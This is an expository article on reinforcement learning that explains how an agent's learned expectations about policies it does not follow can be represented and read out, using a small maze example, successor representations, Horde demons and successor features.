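# What a learned agent expects of policies it is not following, and how to read it out

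## What it means to expect something of a policy one is not following

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent (an animal, a person or a computer program) learns to act from the rewards that follow its actions. An agent that has learned this way expects certain outcomes, such as food at the end of a corridor or the loss of a rook after a particular chess move. Most of these expectations concern what the agent is about to do, but others may concern what would happen if it behaved differently. Neuroscientists have looked for this second kind in the brains of rats and people, and computer scientists have looked for it in trained neural networks. "Behaved differently" can mean that a single step changed, that a chance event turned out differently, or that the agent followed an entirely different way of acting, and evidence for one of these is often no evidence for the others.

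Sutton and Barto (2018) describe the setting as a loop in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the environment is in a state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$. The agent then receives a reward $r$, a single number, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. A policy, written $\pi(a\mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in every state, including states the agent will never reach by following that policy.

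Agents usually have more than the next reward at stake. A discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes each further step into the future count for less, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its size. The value of a state is the total discounted reward to expect from there under a given policy. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s\right],$$

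where $r_t$ is the reward that the agent collects in state $s_t$. The action value adds the condition that the first action is $a$, after which the agent follows $\pi$:

$$Q_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots\,\big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\big].$$

(Sutton and Barto date each reward one step later. Their convention would turn the 0.81 in the example below into 0.9.)

Values at neighbouring states constrain each other. The value of a state equals the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next, averaged over its actions and their results. This is the Bellman equation, with $R(s,a)$ for the expected reward:

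$$V_\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V_\pi(s')\Big].$$

An agent that does not know $p$ can still use the equation to check its guesses against experience. On each step it compares its estimate for the state it was in with the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the state it has reached. The gap is the temporal-difference error, or TD error,

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

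and temporal-difference learning moves $V(s_t)$ by a fraction $\eta$ of it, the learning rate.

### Three ways of not doing something

A maze with six places shows the different things that "behaving differently" can mean. The agent starts at S. Left leads to A, and A leads only to C. Right leads to B, where the agent can go left to D or right to E. The episode ends at C, D or E. The reward is 1 at C, 2 at E and 0 everywhere else, and $\gamma=0.9$.

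An agent whose policy is to go left wherever there is a choice reaches C after two steps, so $V(S)=0.9^2\times 1=0.81$. TD learning arrives at this value by correcting the estimates in reverse order, starting at C. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and the learning rate is 1. On the first run, the only error comes at C, and $V(C)$ becomes 1. On the second run, the agent steps from A to C, whose estimate is now 1, so $V(A)$ becomes 0.9. On the third run, $V(S)$ becomes 0.81.

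Suppose this agent turns right at S once and then returns to its policy. At B the policy prescribes left, so the agent ends at D with nothing. The action value measures the expected return of such a **one-time deviation**, so $Q_\pi(S,\text{right})=0$. Murphy calls the difference $Q_\pi(s,a)-V_\pi(s)$ the advantage of the action. Here it is $-0.81$, so by this measure turning right is a mistake.

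An agent that goes right at both junctions follows a different policy. It reaches E and earns $0.81\times 2=1.62$, twice what the always-left agent earns. The always-left agent can therefore be correct about its one-time deviation and still miss the best policy, because going right at the first junction helps only if the agent also goes right at the second. Sutton and Barto prove a related result, the policy improvement theorem. Suppose that, in every state, taking the new policy's action once and then returning to the old policy is at least as good as following the old policy throughout. Then the new policy is at least as good overall. The converse is false, because always going right is the better policy in this maze even though going right only once at S is worse than always going left.

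The remaining case needs an agent that acts at random. Suppose a second agent goes left with probability 0.9 at each junction and right with probability 0.1. On most runs it ends at C, but the same policy could by chance have taken it through B. The path through B on those runs is called an **unsampled branch**. The agent's ordinary value already includes the expected return from such branches: $V(S)=0.9\times 0.81+0.1\times 0.162\approx 0.745$, where 0.162 is the value of turning right and then following the same random policy at B. An experimenter who finds signs of B in this agent at S has therefore learned something about how it represents its own policy, but not whether it represents any other.

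The learning rule decides which of these quantities an agent's number for "right" stands for. In Q-learning, which Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, give as the canonical method of its kind, the agent updates $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

the value of the best next action, whatever action it really takes next. Give two copies of the random agent the same long experience of the maze. If one copy learns from its own next actions, its estimate for turning right at S settles near 0.162. The other, with Q-learning, settles near 1.62. Both numbers are accurate, and they concern different policies.

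### What experience can and cannot correct

Sutton and Barto call the policy that an agent follows, and that produces its experience, the behaviour policy. They call the policy that a prediction is about the target policy. An agent can learn about the target policy even when the two differ. In one of their examples, the target policy is to stop drawing cards in blackjack only at 20 or 21, and the experience comes from a player who draws or stops at random. They used this experience to estimate the value of a single hand under the target policy. By simulating a hundred million games, they put the true value at about $-0.277$. Two methods of reweighting the random player's results came close to it after 1,000 games.

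Such methods need coverage, meaning that the agent's experience must include the states the target policy would visit and the actions it would take there. Sutton and Barto state the condition as $\pi(a\mid s)>0$ implying $b(a\mid s)>0$, where $b$ is the behaviour policy. The always-left agent violates this condition for every target policy that turns right at S, and it never reaches B. If it keeps its estimates in a table, the entry for B keeps its initial value. If it uses a neural network, its estimates for different places share parameters, so learning about A and C will shift the estimate for B as well. In both cases, the agent has no observations from B to confirm or correct its estimate.

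The random agent satisfies the condition for the always-right policy, but barely. The standard correction, importance sampling, weights each run by its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. A run from S through B to E has probability 1 under the target and 0.01 under the agent's own policy, so its weight is 100, and all other runs have weight zero. The resulting estimate is correct on average, but in a batch of 100 runs there is about a 37 per cent chance ($0.99^{100}$) that the agent never reaches E, in which case the estimate is zero. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes more generally that a finite dataset may miss state-action pairs that matter to the target policy even where the coverage condition holds.

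Coverage is thus better treated as a matter of degree. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) reports an experiment that mixed data from the target policy with data from a policy chosen to cover it very little. Most of the methods tested got worse as the share of data from the target policy fell. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys theory in which a single coefficient measures how well a fixed dataset covers the states that a target policy visits. A larger coefficient means the learner needs more data. When it is infinite, no amount of data from the same source guarantees a better policy without further assumptions.

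However, the evidence behind a prediction includes all the experience that shaped it, and an agent's present habits may be a poor guide to that experience. An agent that wandered through the whole maze early in training and later settled on going left has evidence about B, even if the evidence is old.

### Why anyone would want to know

An agent can act on an expectation that its own behaviour never tests. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed store of past games. The agent stopped drawing cards too early because, according to the expectations they extracted from it, it overestimated its chance of going bust (exceeding 21) on another card. A player who stops draws no card, so playing this way produces no evidence against the belief. An observer who sees only the cautious play cannot tell whether it comes from a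 false belief about the cards or from, say, a reward that penalises losses heavily, and a designer would fix these two faults in different ways.

Whether an agent intended an outcome also depends on the options it passed over. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes that an agent intended an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would have made that other action just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, a surgical robot's patient dies during an operation. Guaranteeing that the patient would also die without surgery would not make withholding surgery just as good for the robot, so the robot did not intend the death. Applying the test requires knowing what the agent expected of the action it did not take.

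### Getting a reading, and judging it

The most direct way to read out what an agent expects is to have it learn explicit predictions during training and then look them up. A value is already a prediction, but it compresses the future into one number. Yau and colleagues had their agents learn, alongside each action value, which later states the agent expected to visit. This is close to the successor representation, which gives, for each state, the expected discounted number of future visits to every other state under one policy. The researcher decides in advance what the agent predicts and under which policy, so the meaning of the prediction is clear. But someone has to build the predictor in before training, and an agent that other people have already trained rarely has one.

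For an agent like that, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a chosen quantity from the network's internal activations (the numbers that its units compute for a given input). If a probe can predict, from the activations of various maze agents standing at S, which way each would turn at B, then the activations contain that information. However, the network may not use it, and a powerful enough probe may compute the answer itself from other information in the activations. Researchers therefore also intervene by changing the activations in the way that the probe associates with a different answer, then checking whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. This test is harder to apply to courses that the agent does not take. The always-left agent never reaches B, so nobody can watch it turn there. Researchers have to look for the effect at S instead, where a raised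 expectation of reaching E should push the agent towards going right.

We can also infer an agent's expectations from its choices, without access to its activations. If we gradually lower the reward at C, an agent that acts on the value of 0.162 will switch to the right once the reward falls below 0.2, and one that acts on 1.62 will switch once it falls below 2. The switching point therefore distinguishes the two expectations. It still leaves a good deal undetermined, because the agent might be mistaken about where the turns at B lead or about the reward at E, and both errors can produce the same switch. Observing more varied choices rules out some of these possibilities, and under some conditions it determines a whole world model, which predicts the next state for each state and action.

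A researcher who claims that an agent expects something of a policy it is not following has to answer three questions, whatever the method. Does the agent hold the expectation, or did the probe or the researcher's assumptions supply it? Does the expectation concern a different policy, or only a one-time deviation from the agent's current policy or an unsampled branch of it? Is the expectation accurate?

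To judge whether an agent's expectations of a policy are accurate, we have to compare them with what actually happens when that policy is followed. This is simple for a program in a simulated maze, because we can put it at B, force the actions that the target policy would take, and record the results. Yau and colleagues compared their blackjack agents' expectations with simulated play in roughly this way, and they list several reasons why the two can disagree, including differences between the training and test environments and systematic biases in the learning method. The comparison is harder with a rat, since an experimenter can place the animal at B but cannot easily make it follow a policy that it has never adopted.

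## The successor representation: expected future states under one policy

The always-left agent's action value for turning right at S is 0. An observer cannot tell from that number alone whether the agent expects to end up at D, or expects to reach E and find nothing there. The successor representation (SR) distinguishes these possibilities by storing the states the agent expects to visit separately from the rewards.

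Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the SR for another reason, to help an agent generalize between states. An agent learns values faster if what it learns about one state carries over to similar states, and Dayan argued that states should count as similar when their successors are similar. Two squares on either side of a wall are close together, but an agent may go on to visit quite different places from each. Dayan had already found, in *Navigating through Temporal Difference*, that an agent on a grid with a barrier performed better when its network learned its own internal coding of the input.

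### Counting future visits

Each entry of the SR is an expected number of visits, discounted in the same way as a reward. For a starting state $s$, a future state $s'$ and a policy $\pi$,

$$M_\pi(s,s')=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}[s_t=s']\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[s_t=s']$ is 1 if the agent is at $s'$ at time $t$ and 0 otherwise. In the maze with $\gamma=0.9$, the always-left agent's row for S is S 1, A 0.9, C 0.81, with 0 for every other place. Its row for B is B 1, D 0.9. The entries are not probabilities, and an agent that kept coming back to a place would have an entry above 1 for it. (Carvalho and colleagues start the count one step later, which would make the row for S read A 1, C 0.9.)

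The whole table follows from single steps. Let $P(s,s')=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability that the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$ in one step under its policy. The probability of being at $s'$ after $t$ steps is then the matching entry of the matrix power $P^t$, so

$$M_\pi=I+\gamma P+\gamma^2P^2+\gamma^3P^3+\dots,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying the series by $\gamma P$ gives the same series without its first term, so $\gamma P M_\pi=M_\pi-I$. Rearranging gives

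$$M_\pi=(I-\gamma P)^{-1}.$$

In the maze, $P$ has a 1 for the steps from S to A, A to C and B to D, and 0 everywhere else, because runs end at C, D and E. No run takes more than two steps, so $P^3=0$ and the series is $I+0.9P+0.81P^2$.

To turn visits into value, the agent multiplies the expected visits to each state by the reward there and adds up the results:

$$V_\pi(s)=\sum_{s'}M_\pi(s,s')\,R(s'),$$

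with $R(s')$ for the average reward that the agent collects at $s'$ under $\pi$. For S this gives $0.81\times1=0.81$, the same value as before.

An agent that does not know $P$ can learn the rows from experience. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, give the TD update. After a step from $s$ to $s'$, the agent moves its whole row for $s$ towards one visit to $s$ plus the discounted row for $s'$:

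$$M(s,\cdot)\leftarrow M(s,\cdot)+\eta\big[\mathbf{1}_s+\gamma M(s',\cdot)-M(s,\cdot)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_s$ is a row with a 1 at $s$ and 0 elsewhere. The bracket is a TD error with one entry per state. If all entries start at zero and the learning rate is 1, the always-left agent learns its row for S in three runs. After the first run, each row holds only the visit to its own state. On the second run, S takes over A's row at a discount and becomes S 1, A 0.9, and A's own row then gains C 0.9. On the third run, C enters the row for S as 0.81.

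This update doesn't use reward, so an agent can learn the successor representation by wandering through an empty maze before any reward is placed in it. It is less certain that animals and people learn it one step at a time. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, point out that researchers have often assumed this but have mostly not compared the assumption with alternatives such as eligibility traces, which use each new observation to update the predictions for several earlier states at once.

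### The row for turning right

To compare actions, the agent needs a row for each action it could take first. The row for turning right at S starts with the visit to S and adds the discounted row for B, giving 1 for S, 0.9 for B and 0.81 for D. Since D pays nothing, turning right gets a value of 0, which is correct if the agent departs from its policy only once. This value cannot include the 1.62 from going right twice, because the policy goes left at B, so the row has no entry for E. The row is easy to mistake for a forecast of what turning right makes possible, because it lists states several steps ahead.

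The always-left agent can learn this row if an experimenter occasionally forces it to turn right at S and then lets it carry on. From these runs, it learns accurately what happens at B under its own policy but learns nothing about E.

A stored row can also go out of date when the agent's policy changes. Suppose the agent learned to go left at B when E was still empty, but kept a row for turning right at B (B 1, E 0.9) from early exploration. Once it learns that E now has a reward of 2, it can compute 1.8 for going right at B and 0 for going left, so it would turn right if it got to B. But the row for turning right at S is still based on going left at B, to D. The agent therefore doesn't go to B, because its expectation at S is for a policy it has given up.

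### New rewards, new passages and new choices

Separating places from rewards helps when a reward changes. If the reward at D rises from 0 to 3, and the agent learns this by being placed at D and is then returned to S, the stored row immediately gives $0.81\times3=2.43$ for turning right. This value is correct, and no policy could do better, because D is now the best destination in the maze. An agent with only a cached action value, a single number stored from past runs, would have to travel from S to D again before its estimate of 0 could change.

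Suppose D is set back to 0 and the passage from B now leads to E instead of D. The always-left policy would then take the agent from B to E, so turning right at S is worth 1.62 even as a one-time deviation. If the agent discovers the new passage by starting at B, its row for B becomes B 1, E 0.9. But its row for turning right at S still lists D, so the agent still values turning right at 0. That row changes only when the agent steps from S to B again or replays a memory of that step. With a learning rate of 1, one such update changes the row to S 1, B 0.9, E 0.81.

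An agent that stored rows only for states and valued each action by looking one step ahead would get this case right, because it would use B's new row directly. It would fail if a longer corridor separated S from B. Russek and colleagues simulated such agents in grid versions of the psychologist Edward Tolman's rat mazes. After exploring at random and then learning about a reward by being at its location, the agent took the shortest path from the start on its first attempt. But when a barrier blocked the usual route and the agent met it only from the neighbouring square, the rows for squares further back did not change, so the agent headed for the barrier. Russek and colleagues varied the parameters widely, but no setting let an algorithm pass a test it had failed.

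The map can also give wrong values after a reward changes, if the new reward makes a different choice better at a later state. If the reward at E rises from 2 to 10, going right twice becomes worth 8.1. But the row for turning right at S has no entry for E, so the value computed from it stays at 0. Russek and colleagues call tests of this kind policy revaluation.

The table below compares what three agents would compute for turning right at S. All three learned under the always-left policy and then saw the change only where it happened. The agent with a world model also knows where every passage leads and searches for the best way to continue.

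| Change in the maze | Cached action value | Stored successor row | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.62 |
| D pays 3 | 0 | 2.43 | 2.43 |
| The passage from B to D now leads to E | 0 | 0 | 1.62 |
| E pays 10 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |

The SR thus lies between a cached value and a world model. An agent with a world model has to string single steps together for every decision, which is slow when there are many states. Carvalho and colleagues describe the SR as a compilation of such a model, with the answers to certain questions worked out in advance. The agent can then find a value by multiplying one row of the SR by the list of rewards, however far away those rewards are. The SR needs more storage than a table of state values. For a maze with 1,000 places, it has a million entries rather than 1,000.

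Carvalho and colleagues also write that the SR discards information about individual transitions. This is true of any single row, but somebody with the complete and accurate matrix could compute the one-step probabilities as $P=(I-M_\pi^{-1})/\gamma$. These probabilities cover only the steps that the policy takes. The passage from B to E is missing from the always-left agent's $P$, and no calculation on that agent's matrix of states can recover it.

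### The same calculation in web search

PageRank, Google's original algorithm for ranking web pages, scores each page by the share of time a random walker following links would spend on it. In personalised PageRank, the walker sometimes jumps back to a chosen starting page $s$. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (Millidge, 2025) shows that personalised PageRank and the SR use the same matrix. If the walker follows a link with probability $\gamma$ and jumps back to $s$ with probability $1-\gamma$, a page reached $t$ links after the last jump has weight $\gamma^t$, the same weight the SR gives a visit $t$ steps ahead. The share of time the walker spends on each page is the SR's row for $s$ multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which makes the shares add up to 1.

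This holds for walks that never end naturally. In the maze, a walker under the always-left policy would also have to return to S after reaching C. It would then divide its time between S, A and C in the ratio 1 : 0.9 : 0.81, or about 37, 33 and 30 per cent. In this comparison, $\gamma$ can also be read as the chance that the walk continues.

Millidge also treats PageRank's starting page as the counterpart of the reward. This comparison needs more care, because value depends on visits from the current state to the rewarded one, whereas PageRank counts visits from the starting page to all the others. The two agree if every step is as likely as its reverse, which is not true of one-way links or most policies.

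The same paper makes the stronger claim that the long-run distribution of a random walk is enough to produce optimal policies for different rewards. The maze is a counterexample. Under a policy that chooses left or right with equal probability, turning right at S leads to D half the time and to E half the time. If E pays 1.9, the random-walk map gives $0.81\times0.95\approx0.77$ for turning right and 0.81 for turning left. It therefore favors left, although going right twice is worth 1.54. The random-walk map includes every passage, unlike the always-left map, but it averages over the turns at each junction, whereas a good policy would take the better one.

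### Repairing the dependence on one policy

One possible repair is to store single steps and recalculate $M_\pi$ from them before each decision. Russek and colleagues simulated an agent that does this. It handles the rerouted passage, because the new step enters $P$ straight away. It still fails when E's reward rises, because $P$ also contains the agent's old habit of going left at B.

Replay can also remove the habit. In another algorithm from Russek and colleagues, the agent stores the steps it has taken and revisits them between decisions. Each time, it updates the row as if its next action would be the best one under the current rewards, much as Q-learning does with values. In the maze, replaying the step from S to B would add the row for turning right at B to the row for S, which would then include E. When the agent replayed 10,000 randomly drawn steps after a larger reward appeared,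 it found the shortest path to that reward. With too little replay, it could still adapt to a new reward as the ordinary SR does, but not to new passages or new choices. Replay therefore lets the agent form expectations about a policy it has never followed from start to finish, as long as it has taken each step before and remembers it.

Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, avoid relearning by changing how the agent combines the map with the rewards. In their method, linear reinforcement learning, the agent keeps a map for a default policy $\pi^d$ and pays a cost for departing from it. Its net reward in each state is

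$$r(s)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^d),$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the agent's action probabilities differ from the default ones and $\lambda$ sets the price of the difference. With this cost included, the agent can find the best values $v^*$ without searching through sequences of choices:

$$\exp(v^*/\lambda)=D\,G\,\exp(r/\lambda).$$

Here $r$ lists the rewards at the goals, which are places where a run ends, and $G$ holds the probabilities of stepping from each ordinary state to each goal under the default policy. The matrix $D$ is the default representation,

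$$D=\big(\mathrm{diag}(\exp(-r_N/\lambda))-T\big)^{-1},$$

where $T$ holds the default policy's steps between ordinary states and $r_N$ the rewards in those states, usually a small cost for moving.

If every move has the same reward $-c$, then $D$ is the SR of the default policy with $\gamma=e^{-c/\lambda}$, up to a constant factor. The improvement comes from averaging exponentials, because such an average depends mostly on its largest term, and its logarithm is therefore close to the maximum that a careful planner would find.

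Suppose the default policy in the maze goes left or right with equal probability, moving has no cost, and $\lambda=0.25$. The rewards of 0 at D and 2 at E become $e^0=1$ and $e^8\approx2{,}981$, with an average of about 1,491. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by 0.25 gives B a value of 1.83, close to the 2 available at E. A has a value of 1. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to its default probability times $\exp(v^*/\lambda)$ for the state it leads to, so it turns right at S with probability 0.96. Without discounting, the ordinary SR for the same random policy would give both A and B a value of 1. If the reward at state D or E changes, the agent only has to replace $r$, because $D$ and $G$ don't depend on the size of the rewards.

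Piray and Daw found that a single stored map, $D$, with a small calculation for each new goal, gave the shortest path between every two places in a 10-by-10 maze. In 100 simulations of a seven-level decision tree with random costs, the method came close to the lowest possible cost. A new barrier changes the map, but the agent can correct $D$ with a calculation that involves only the states whose exits have changed, instead of inverting the whole matrix again.

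The default policy still influences the result. If the default in the maze goes left 90 per cent of the time, the agent turns right at S with a probability of only 0.38 at the same $\lambda$. An action with zero probability under the default stays at zero, so with an always-left default the agent would never reach E, whatever the reward there. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces the bias but makes the exponentials enormous, and Piray and Daw suggest that a brain with limited precision would struggle to handle them.

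The method also assumes that the agent can choose its next state. Piray and Daw describe a task in which both actions at one state lead to a gain of 10 or a loss of 10 with equal probability. An agent using linear reinforcement learning treats the gain as something it can choose, so it overestimates the value of that state and chooses it over a state with a higher expected reward. Piray and Daw extend the method to chance events with an approximation that works in a standard two-step laboratory task but fails in this one.

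Another approach is to keep several maps and infer which one fits the current situation. Madarasz (2019), in *Better transfer learning with inferred successor maps*, starts from the fact that a map depends on old rewards even though it doesn't store them. The agent learned the map while following a policy that led to those rewards, so the map barely covers places away from the usual routes. If the goal moves far away, the agent may keep returning to the old site or take a needlessly long route to the new one.

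Madarasz's agent groups the tasks it has seen by where their rewards were and keeps a successor map for each group. As it moves, it compares the rewards it collects before and after visiting each place with those it would expect for each group, and updates its belief about which group the current task belongs to. At every step it samples one map according to these beliefs and uses it to choose an action.

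In one experiment, the start and goal in a grid changed every 20 trials, and the agent knew where the new goal was. Madarasz added walls so that the map of a random walk could not be used to select the best actions. An agent with four maps took fewer steps in total than one with a single map. It also did better than an adaptation of generalised policy improvement, which evaluates all stored policies and picks the action with the highest value among them. Giving this method ten maps made it worse, so a lack of storage did not explain the difference. Madarasz argues that comparing values can favour the wrong map, because a policy sharply tuned to an old goal near the new one may receive a lower value than a vaguer, less helpful policy. In another experiment, with penalties and unannounced changes of goal, the agent with several maps again did best, this time with an added bonus for exploring.

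Keeping several maps lets an agent hold expectations about policies it used to follow, but does not by itself provide expectations about policies it has never tried. If an agent in our maze has one map from a period of going to C and another from a period of going to D, it can switch between them when the rewards change, but neither map has an entry for E in its row for S.

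## Agents trained to predict many policies at once

Researchers can choose a set of policies and train an agent to predict what each would lead to, using experience the agent gathered while following other policies. The agent then has a prediction for each chosen policy, even if it has never followed that policy, and researchers know which policy each prediction is about. The predictions may still be inaccurate, and researchers have tested their accuracy less often than they have tested how well such agents perform.

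### A robot with many predictions

A value function doesn't have to be about reward. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, let an agent predict the total of any signal, under any policy, up to any stopping point. They call this a general value function. It amounts to a question with a target policy $\pi$, a signal $r$ to add up at each step, and a stopping rule $\gamma(s)$, the probability of continuing on arrival in state $s$. The question can also include a final amount $u(s)$, which counts only at the stopping point. The answer is the expected total

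$$q(s,a;\pi,\gamma,r,u)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T}r(S_k)+u(S_T)\;\middle|\;S_t=s,\,A_t=a\right],$$

where the agent follows $\pi$ after its first action and $T$ is the step at which the prediction stops. A constant $\gamma$ of 0.9 has the same effect as discounting by 0.9. To ask how long a robot could drive forward before hitting something, we set the policy to "always forward", let the signal be 1 at every step, and stop when the front sensor detects an obstacle close by.

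Horde gives each question its own small learner, called a demon, and all the demons learn from the same stream of experience. Sutton and colleagues ran it on the Critterbot, a wheeled robot with sensors for light, heat, magnetic fields and nearby obstacles. For the obstacle question, the robot cycled between driving forward, reversing and resting, so it followed the target policy only part of the time. The researchers compared the demon's predictions with the number of steps the robot then took to reach the obstacle, and they matched well in each of three sensor ranges. Another demon predicted how long the spinning robot would take to stop. Its predictions adjusted when the researchers moved the robot from carpet into the air and then onto a wooden floor.

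In both experiments, the robot regularly carried out the target policy for a while. In a harder experiment, it turned left, turned right or stopped at random for 100,000 steps, a little under three hours. Meanwhile, eight demons each learned a policy for maximising one sensor reading. The researchers occasionally paused the learning and let the robot follow each learned policy for 250 steps, ten times from each of three starting angles. All eight policies became nearly optimal. Learning one policy by following it took about 25,000 steps, so learning all eight from random turning took only four times as long. In another experiment, the robot drove at random for about 8.5 hours and learned from this to drive towards a light.

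These tests show that the learned policies work, but they are weaker evidence that the predictions behind them are accurate. A demon chooses well if it ranks the actions correctly, even if all its predicted totals are too high. For the eight policies, Sutton and colleagues report the sensor readings the robot achieved but do not compare them with the demons' predictions. They also ran thousands of demons at once on laptops, but the follow-up *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (2012) notes that the original work included no experiments on how well Horde learns at scale.

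### Learning about one policy from another's data

Suppose the robot turns right 10 per cent of the time and the target policy always turns right. Importance sampling on single actions, rather than whole runs, gives a right turn a weight, or importance ratio, of $1/0.1=10$ and any other action a weight of 0, so nine samples in ten are ignored. The ratios multiply over successive choices, so after three choices only one sample in 1,000 has a nonzero weight, and that weight is 1,000. The weights still average 1, but their standard deviation is about 32.

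TD learning does not need long matching sequences. As in Q-learning, each update can use the demon's prediction for the target policy's next action, whatever the robot does next. The robot then needs only one right turn from each position, and the turns can come from different runs. Horde's algorithm uses importance ratios only to pass each error back to earlier steps, and it also multiplies their influence by 0.4 or less at each step.

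However, correcting one prediction with another can go wrong when the two share parameters. Suppose the reward at E is 0 in our maze, so always turning right is worth nothing. A badly designed agent computes both values from one number $\theta$, using $\theta$ for turning right at S and $2\theta$ for turning right at B. The correct setting is $\theta=0$, but the agent starts at $\theta=1$ with a learning rate of 0.1.

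When the agent turns right at S, it moves $\theta$ towards $0.9\times2\theta$, which multiplies $\theta$ by 1.08. When it turns right at B and finds nothing at E, the correction multiplies $\theta$ by 0.6. An agent that always goes right makes both updates on every run, so each run multiplies $\theta$ by about 0.65 and $\theta$ soon gets close to zero. The random agent turns right at B only once for every ten right turns at S, too rarely to offset the increases. Ten updates of the first kind and one of the second multiply $\theta$ by $1.08^{10}\times0.6\approx1.3$, so the estimate grows without limit even though the agent has never received a reward at E.

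*Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) credits gradient temporal-difference algorithms with first solving this problem while keeping the computation per step constant, as long as the behaviour policy stays fixed or changes slowly. Horde uses one of these algorithms, which keeps a second set of weights to correct the direction of each update. But Horde's predictions are weighted sums of fixed features, and the guarantee does not automatically extend to the deep networks in later systems.

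### Combining stored policies

Horde needs a new demon for every signal. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this for signals that are mixtures of the same ingredients. They describe each step by a list of features $\phi$, such as whether the agent found food or water, and write the reward as $r=\phi^\top\mathbf{w}$, where $\mathbf{w}$ holds the current worth of each feature. The agent learns the successor features

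$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi_t\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\,a_0=a\right],$$

and obtains the action value for any such reward as $Q^\pi(s,a)=\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top\mathbf{w}$. With one feature for each place, $\psi^\pi$ is the successor representation. When an animal becomes thirsty, only $\mathbf{w}$ changes. Each entry of $\psi^\pi$ is also a general value function, with one feature as its signal.

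An agent that has stored successor features for several policies can combine them by generalised policy improvement, taking in each state the action with the highest value under any stored policy:

$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\max_i\tilde Q^{\pi_i}(s,a),$$

where $\tilde Q^{\pi_i}$ is the estimated action value of the stored policy $\pi_i$. Barreto and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, then

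$$Q^\pi(s,a)\ge\max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)-\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With exact estimates, the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state. Errors in the estimates can weaken this guarantee substantially. At $\gamma=0.9$, errors of 0.1 allow a shortfall of up to 2, so the guarantee would be useless in a maze where the best reward is 2.

Suppose the agent has stored an always-left and an always-right policy, and the rewards are now 3 at C, 0 at D and 2 at E. From S, the left policy is worth 2.43 and the right policy 1.62, so the agent goes left. If it starts at B, the left policy is worth 0 and the right policy 1.8, so it goes right. The resulting policy (left at S, right at B) differs from both stored ones and does as well as the better of them from either place.

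The agent can only use rewards that its stored policies reach. With one policy for going to C and another for going to D, it would still miss a better reward at E. This is consistent with the theorem, since neither stored policy reaches E from S.

A second theorem bounds the loss compared with the best possible policy for the new reward:

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\min_j\lVert\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}_j\rVert+\epsilon\Big),$$

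where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size of a feature vector and $\mathbf{w}_j$ are the weights of the tasks the agent has already solved. The agent should therefore do well on a task that resembles an old one. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to rewards that the features cannot express exactly.

The agent's value for an action is a forecast of the return from taking that action and then following one stored policy to the end. But the agent chooses again at every step, and Barreto and colleagues point out that the highest stored value is in general not the value of any particular policy. If the stored values are exact, the agent can expect a return at least as high as the forecast, and possibly higher.

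Barreto and colleagues tested the method in four simulated rooms containing three types of object. The rewards for the objects changed at random every 20,000 steps, giving 250 tasks in all. The agent's average return was more than double that of another method that reused old policies, which in turn had about twice the return of Q-learning. In another test, a simulated arm trained on four of twelve target positions also improved on the other eight.

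### A description of the policy as an input

We can train one network that takes a description of the policy as an extra input, instead of storing a predictor for every policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares a similar network, which takes a goal as input, to a Horde with infinitely many demons. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) applies the policy-input approach to successor features, with a network that learns $\psi(s,a,z)$, where the vector $z=e(\pi)$ describes the policy.

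*Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) notes that such a network could evaluate any policy from its description. The choice of description limits which policies the network can cover. A convenient choice, discussed in *Robust Successor Features* (2026), is the reward weights, so that $z=\mathbf{w}$ stands for the policy that is best for $\mathbf{w}$. The network then covers only policies that are best for some weighting of the chosen features. It also has to interpolate for descriptions not used in training, so the agent may have expectations about a policy it has neither followed nor trained on.

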